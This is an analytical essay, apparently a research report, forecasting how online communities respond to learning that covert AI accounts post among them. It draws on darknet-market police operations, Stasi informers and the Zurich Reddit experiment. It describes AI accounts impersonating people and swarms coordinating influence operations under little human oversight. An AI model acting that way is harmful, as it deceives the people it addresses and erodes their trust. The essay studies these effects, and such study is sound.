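Hansa's drug buyers faced a small chance of a very large loss, while most forum members face a larger chance of a small loss from being deceived by an AI account. The two risks can be equally bad on average, since a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 50% chance of losing 20 both average out to a loss of 10. But people learn faster from frequent small losses. A buyer may order for years without meeting an officer and learn almost nothing about how common officers are. Somebody who wastes an hour a week arguing with machines will soon change which conversations he joins, even if he never learns to recognise a machine.

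The Dutch police and the FBI chose when to tell their users about their operations, and they said when those operations had begun. People who run covert AI accounts rarely have a reason to disclose them. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In August 2026 the social network X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which had posted against AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Users who read such news can seldom tell whether they encountered any of the accounts.

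The operation may also have no end. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter* describes Russia's AI-made propaganda as a production system, which, unlike a campaign, doesn't have to end. This limits what we can learn from the darknet markets, because researchers measured their recovery from a known date, when the bad news was over. A community that reads about new fake accounts every few weeks has no such date, and its members may keep adjusting or stop paying attention.

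Meeting in person would have exposed all of the Zurich accounts, though it did not expose Mark Kennedy. Such meetings will be a less decisive test if Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues are right that operations mixing people and AI will come before fully autonomous ones. People in a mixed operation supply local knowledge and credibility while the AI supplies volume, so a friendly person who turns up at a meeting may also be running thirty AI accounts.

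### Undeclared AI that works for ordinary members

Hidden AI agents don't always work against a community. People now use personal agents to browse, write and fill in forms. Fortune (2026) cites a security company's estimate that traffic from agents that take actions on the web grew by 7,851% in a year. That growth must have started from a small base, since programs that collect training data still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

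Such an agent might answer a buyer's question or reply in a thread under its owner's name. If the owner doesn't disclose this, other members are unknowingly talking to a machine, though it serves the person they think they are talking to. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think that personal AI could help people who lack time or language skills to take part, provided they disclose it and do not impersonate anyone. Members who disclose AI use tend to be trusted less, so many will not disclose it.

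Hostile accounts are much harder to find when genuine members also use AI to write their posts. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are hostile AI agents and 1,500 belong to genuine members whose assistants write for them. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 1,600 accounts, and only about 6% of them would be hostile. Members want to know whom an account serves, and they could not learn that from the detector.

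Some communities will decide that any undeclared AI is a betrayal, because members came to talk to each other. Others will care only about the operator's purpose. For example, a poetry group would be scandalized to learn that AI wrote a quarter of its posts, while people who sell used bicycles would hardly mind.

### Five predictions

These predictions cover the two years after a community's members learn that covert AI agents write at least one in twenty of its posts. The Zurich accounts wrote a far smaller share, one comment in 470. The percentages are judgements, because there are no data to calculate them from.

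There is about an 80% chance that most regular members will stay. Most regular darknet users were trading elsewhere within days of a closure, and most Reddit commenters meant to keep buying after the Hansa announcement. Those people wanted drugs that were hard to get elsewhere, and the drugs still came. A discussion forum, however, offers human company, which covert AI agents dilute. Members who stay may also keep reading but stop posting, and a forum whose members only read will soon have nothing genuine to offer. A test of this prediction should therefore count people who post as well as people who visit.

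Members will deal more with people they already know. In the Bitcoin data, stable pairs of traders kept trading through market closures, and some software projects began to ask for vouching. Confidence is about 70%, partly because the shift may be small: stable pairs were rare, and most displaced traders went to the next big market. An AI account can also easily build a long acquaintance by chatting every day for a year. If members learn that some of their oldest online friends were machines, they may stop treating familiarity as a safeguard. They would then prefer people they have met in person, which rules out most of an online community.

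Newcomers and anonymous members will bear most of the burden. This is the best supported of the five predictions, at about 85%, because communities with very different members have all responded this way. The psychedelics forum demanded a longer record, Madrid's activists put new people on probation, and some open-source projects now reject strangers' contributions. Friedman and Resnick's theory explains why, even though a patient agent can meet these requirements more easily than a busy person can. The prediction could fail if checks become quick enough that newcomers hardly notice them, as Reddit hopes its passkeys will be. Communities may also stop favouring old accounts once they realise anybody can buy one.

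There is about a 75% chance that members will accuse more genuine people of being AI. Members of r/RealOrAI became more ready to say "AI" without becoming more accurate. But as agents multiply, there will be fewer genuine members left to accuse, so false accusations will rise only if people accuse more freely, which they probably will at first. Later, if most members use an assistant for something, being called a bot may bother them less. The share of accusations that are false could fall even as the number of false accusations rises.

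People will probably drift towards platforms that seem safer but whose safety they cannot check. AlphaBay's customers went to Hansa, and some of Sky ECC's went to ANOM. For ordinary users, the equivalent would be a private chat server or a site that promises verified humans. The promise may be honest, but users would have to take the company's word for how many accounts it had wrongly verified. Confidence in this forecast is only about 60%, partly because an advertiser running AI accounts can follow people to a new platform but is unlikely to own it, whereas police had planned for Hansa to receive AlphaBay's customers. Many people may also move somewhere they can check, such as a group chat with eight friends.

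### Four kinds of community

If people trust a stranger only when the likely gain exceeds the likely loss, members of a debate forum should react mildly to covert agents. A member who gains 10 from an exchange with a person and loses 10 by wasting time on a machine should carry on until half of the strangers are machines. The loss falls mainly on people who write long, careful replies, so they will probably leave first. Personal testimony, which the Zurich accounts used heavily, should lose value faster than arguments whose sources anybody can check. Members who give less weight to personal stories will be harder to fool, but they will also give less weight to the stories of real survivors of violence or illness.

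A legal marketplace, such as a site for second-hand goods, should see the least change, and nearly all its users will stay. Buyers don't much care whether a person or an AI assistant answers their questions, as long as the parcel arrives. Covert agents do more harm there as customers than as sellers, because one operator can use them to post hundreds of fake positive ratings. Buyers who stop trusting ratings altogether will rely on payment protection and on large established sellers. New sellers may then find the market harder to enter, because they would have to offer discounts for longer than the three months or so that displaced darknet sellers needed.

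Support groups are the communities least likely to keep most of their members, at perhaps 50%. One impostor led many parents of premature babies to stop posting in their group. They had told a stranger things they could not take back. Kind replies from a machine might still help members, and some people will prefer a helper that is openly an AI to one who claims to be human but may not be. Requiring proof, such as a hospital letter, would keep out most AI accounts. But it would create a file of sick people's real names, and members would have to trust whoever kept it. Small groups run by a hospital or charity will probably draw members from large open ones.

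Activists who meet in person have a defence that the other three kinds of community lack, because an AI persona cannot attend their meetings. It can join their chat groups, though, and could do harm there without learning any secrets, as "Marco Jacobs" did in Cardiff. The FBI needed fourteen offices to suggest to one group that informers had reached its leadership, while someone with a hundred AI accounts could spread the same impression in an evening. The most likely damage is therefore false rumours about real organisers. The New York groups' habit of assuming that police were present and keeping few secrets should also help against AI agents.

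Movements whose members live in different countries lose this defence. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research on Malian political debate on Twitter, where much of the posting came from diaspora accounts. People who cannot visit each other might ask mutual friends in the home country to confirm someone's identity, but a government could threaten those friends.

### The Science paper's forecast

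The Science paper concerns malicious swarms, sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate towards a goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. The danger it describes comes mainly from many accounts appearing to agree, rather than from a single convincing impostor. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a swarm can make an opinion seem widely held.

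Schroeder and colleagues forecast some of the consequences that the history of human agents suggests. They expect people who realise how much online speech may be AI-generated to trust platforms and each other less, and to withdraw into private groups or silence. Others may accuse real users of being bots, sometimes deliberately to discredit them. They present these claims as conditional. They also expect some benefits, since private groups can have better norms and readers may return to accountable news outlets.

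They also predict that when feeds fill with AI posts, people and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, shifting attention to celebrities and politicians. There is only a hint of this in police cases, where darknet users gathered on the biggest remaining market after a closure. A famous account usually belongs to the person it claims to, though its owner may be no more honest than anyone else. Unknown people with something worth hearing would get less attention, which is another way newcomers would be harmed.

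The forecast that people will fall silent is less convincing for those who already belong to a community. Schroeder and colleagues give a reason to doubt it, because platforms earn money from people's attention and will act if large numbers leave. They expect companies to reduce manipulation just enough to keep users engaged. A platform with that incentive would want members to feel safe, but would have less reason to let outsiders measure whether they were.

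Some operators may even welcome being caught, believing that exposure causes as much confusion as successful deception. The Dutch police hoped for the same effect with the darknet market Hansa, but darknet trade soon recovered, which suggests that one announcement may not be enough to destroy a community's trust. Repeated announcements about several platforms at once might do more, but nobody has evidence on that.

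The swarms are still mostly a projection. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This is only slightly reassuring, because a well-run swarm would leave little evidence, and the Zurich accounts did not need to be autonomous to fool people for months.

### Is the internet already "dead"?

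The "dead internet" theory came out of online forums in the late 2010s and early 2020s, according to *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025). Its supporters say that bots and AI-generated content have replaced real users' activity, and that platforms rely on them to appear active. If they are right, many community members would do best to assume that a stranger is a machine.

Traffic figures show almost nothing about who writes the posts, although they seem to support the theory. In June 2026 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that bots had overtaken people for the first time, and its tracker put their share at 57.6% of requests. IBM's *The web's top user?* warns that this may not mean what people think. A request is a computer asking for a page, so a program that reads a thousand threads to collect training data makes at least a thousand requests without talking to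 anybody.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026, ran AI detectors on them and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

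If that pace continued, half of all pages would contain AI text by about the end of 2029. But it may not continue, because Visokay and colleagues cite separate figures suggesting that the AI share of *newly published* English-language articles levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. The share of all pages can keep rising for a while as new pages join the old ones, but it should then level off too.

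The AI text is also more common on sites that other sites rarely link to. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected part, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Much of it is probably advertising for local businesses or human writing that a chatbot edited. Very little of the 24% need come from covert agents, since an AI-written description of a restaurant doesn't involve an agent posing as a person.

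The measure could also mislead in future if people move to private groups, which researchers cannot sample. Suppose 24 of every 100 public pages contain AI text, and a quarter of the other 76 move to private groups. AI text would then appear in 24 of the remaining 81 pages, or about 30%, even though no new AI text had been written. People who see the higher figure might then leave the public web too.

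On current evidence, the strong version of the theory is wrong, because most public pages contain no AI text. But nobody knows what share of comments on large social networks comes from covert accounts, which is the number members would need. Believing the theory can do damage even if it is false, much as the FBI's "agent behind every mailbox" idea did among activists.

### The case for adaptation

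Sceptics can point out that earlier warnings overstated what fake accounts achieve. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content that Russia's Internet Research Agency posted around the 2016 American election, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In January 2023, researchers at Georgetown University, Stanford and OpenAI predicted that language models would bring more actors into influence operations, according to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*. DiResta wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that questions remain about whether they influence public opinion.

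This evidence only partly answers the worry, because people can lose trust in a forum without changing their minds about anything. O'Brien's finding that trust recovered among New Zealand environmentalists is more relevant, despite the gaps in his interviews. The experiments also support the sceptics, since players who did not know whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT gave the other player the benefit of the doubt.

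An older experiment suggests that people may adapt by ceasing to care. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014) describes a bot that became surprisingly popular on an online social network by repeating one simple activity. People who were more aware of the bot were more inclined to follow its suggestions about whom to befriend. They may have recognised its name without realising that it was automated. If they did realise, then knowing about a bot offers little protection, and a community could look calm after an exposure while the accounts kept their influence. The experiment also exposed hidden divisions in the community and polarised its members' opinions.

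For most communities, the sceptics are probably right about the first two years. Their argument about who adapts is weaker, because a regular with 200 known contacts can ignore strangers much more easily than a lonely newcomer can. A community that loses a small share of its newcomers every year may look healthy until its regulars begin to age or drift away.

### Did informers make East Germans distrust everyone?

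If covert AI agents became common, people might begin to trust strangers less everywhere, including offline. The best measurement of such a spread comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 142,000 unofficial informers in the 1980s, or 0.84% of the population. They were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. If informers had been distributed at random, someone who knew 50 people would have had about a one in three chance of knowing at least one.

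The Stasi chose where to recruit, so comparing places with many informers to places with few is not enough to isolate the effect of surveillance. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) instead compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government decided nearly everything in East Germany, but each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance strategy, so these counties could be alike in most ways and have very different numbers of informers. The paper also uses only the part of a county's informer density that can be predicted from the rest of its district, which removes the influence of local reasons for recruiting more informers. Before the Second World War, the paired counties had not differed systematically in voter turnout, religion or unemployment.

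The outcomes come from a survey that has followed East Germans since June 1990. Lichter and colleagues assigned people to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they had since moved. An increase of one standard deviation in informers, about 14 more per 10,000 residents, lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 of a standard deviation in the 2003 and 2008 surveys. A separate measure of cooperative behaviour fell by 0.183, and people were 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote. In an earlier version of the paper, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016) also found fewer close friendships and less volunteering where there had been more informers per resident.

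Stasi informers had a small effect on any one person's trust. It would move someone from the median to about the 46th percentile. But the effect was still there more than a decade after the Stasi had gone, far longer than any effect researchers have found on a darknet market. If the relationship were linear, going from no informers to the average density would have lowered trust by about 0.27 standard deviations. Nobody can check that figure, because every county had informers.

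The result depends heavily on the method. Across all counties, trust in strangers was slightly higher where there had been more informers, and the relationship turned negative only when the economists compared neighbours across borders. They suspect that the Stasi recruited more people in places where residents trusted each other more. That is plausible, and the checks on pre-war conditions support the design, but the finding that informers reduced trust rests on the border comparison.

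The comparison between the Stasi and AI accounts is limited in three ways. The Stasi could punish people, for example by blocking a university place or a promotion, and often punished their families too, so lower trust may reflect the punishment as much as the spying. Informers were also people's friends and colleagues, whereas most AI accounts are strangers. Finally, East Germans knew about the informers while they lived among them, so the study measures the effect of decades of suspicion under a dictatorship and cannot isolate the effect of finding out about the informers.

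Informants' names came out later, from 1992, when anyone could ask to read their own Stasi file. The dissident Vera Lengsfeld learned that her husband had informed on her. The writer Lutz Rathenow found that his close friends had not informed on him, and told DW, the German broadcaster, that this was "a positive experience". An accurate list can restore trust as well as destroy it, because it clears everyone who is not on it. The list of Zurich accounts cleared strangers on r/changemyview in the same way.

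Many people chose not to read their Stasi files. Researchers at TU Dresden (2022) surveyed 134 of them. The most common reason was that the information no longer mattered (78.4%), but 54.5% cited the possibility that friends or relatives had been informers, and 44% feared that the file would harm their ability to trust others. The respondents had volunteered after press appeals, so the percentages may not apply to others. A member of a support group might likewise decline a platform's offer to tell her whether a stranger who had comforted her was human.

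East Germans whose friends had informed on them came to trust strangers less, so it is believable that covert AI agents would cause some spread of distrust. A wide spread seems most likely where a government runs the AI accounts and punishes people for what they tell them. Elsewhere the effect should be smaller than the Stasi's, but this is only moderately certain, since a person may meet far more AI accounts than East Germans met informers. The effect also depends on how many people are online. In Africa, where Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues studied Mali and Ethiopia, only 36% of people used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news in 38 countries surveyed. Family, neighbours and local radio would soften the effect there, although journalists and politicians who are online could pass invented opinions on to people who have never seen a bot.
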